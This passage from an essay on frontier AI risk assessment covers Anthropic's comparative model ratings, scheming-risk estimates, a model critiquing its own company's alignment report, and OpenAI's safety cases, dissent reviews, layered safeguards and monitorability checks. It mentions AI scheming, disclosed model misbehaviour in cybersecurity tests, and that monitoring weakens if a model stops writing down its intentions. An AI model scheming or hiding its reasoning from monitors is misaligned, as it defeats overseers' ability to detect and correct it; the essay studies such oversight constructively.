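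Other assessments rely on comparison with a more capable model. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't go beyond the abilities of Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low with current safeguards. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated very low risk, and that it showed no new worrying properties. Such comparisons save a lot of work, and a less capable model is probably less dangerous. But if the assessment of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the one for Opus 5 may be too, for the same reason.

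Bowkis and colleagues want an OSA to give the probability that a model is scheming, while Anthropic rates the risk of serious harm, taking into account safeguards such as monitoring. A model could be slightly more likely to scheme and still pose little risk if the safeguards were good. A model that is less likely to scheme could also pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because it could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

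The ratings are also words rather than numbers. *Claude Opus 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Readers can't tell from this whether the company means one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, which is roughly the difference between the two calculations for the ten papers. A range would let outsiders ask which assumptions it depends on, without the false precision that a single number might have.

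Models have begun to review these assessments. Anthropic had Mythos Preview comment on its alignment report for Opus 4.7 and published the comment. Mythos Preview noted that staff had worked under time pressure, that some questions remained unexplained, and that the evidence for using the model internally was thinner than for earlier generations. These criticisms show that it did more than repeat Anthropic's opinions. But because it is also a Claude model, it may have had the same blind spots as Opus 4.7.

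Anthropic has also revised its opinion after problems emerged. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred to increased uncertainty, discussed in its August risk report, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Griffin fears that this kind of correction will come too late for more powerful systems.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

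OpenAI wants to make such assessments earlier, before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

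Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's review would work. One team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a newly discovered problem could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected training run.

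The dissenting report and the plan for pauses both address shared assumptions. Someone assigned to look for flaws is more likely to ask what ten reassuring results have in common, and pausing all the affected runs makes sense because several safety cases can fail for the same reason. The dissent's value will depend on who writes it. If the dissenter and the training team rely on the same model to read the evidence, the dissenter's estimate will be less independent than it looks.

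The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers some of the rest. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, and later more on the model's alignment.

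Several layers are better than one, but they can share a weakness, just as papers can. Monitors and the researchers who test a model's alignment both find problems more easily if the model writes down its intentions while it reasons, so both layers would weaken if it stopped. OpenAI seems aware of this danger, because it measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment.

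OpenAI now wants other developers to do something similar. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, describes a proposal for common limits on how capable models may become before their developers show that the safeguards are adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start because so much of the other evidence depends on monitoring, but the proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.
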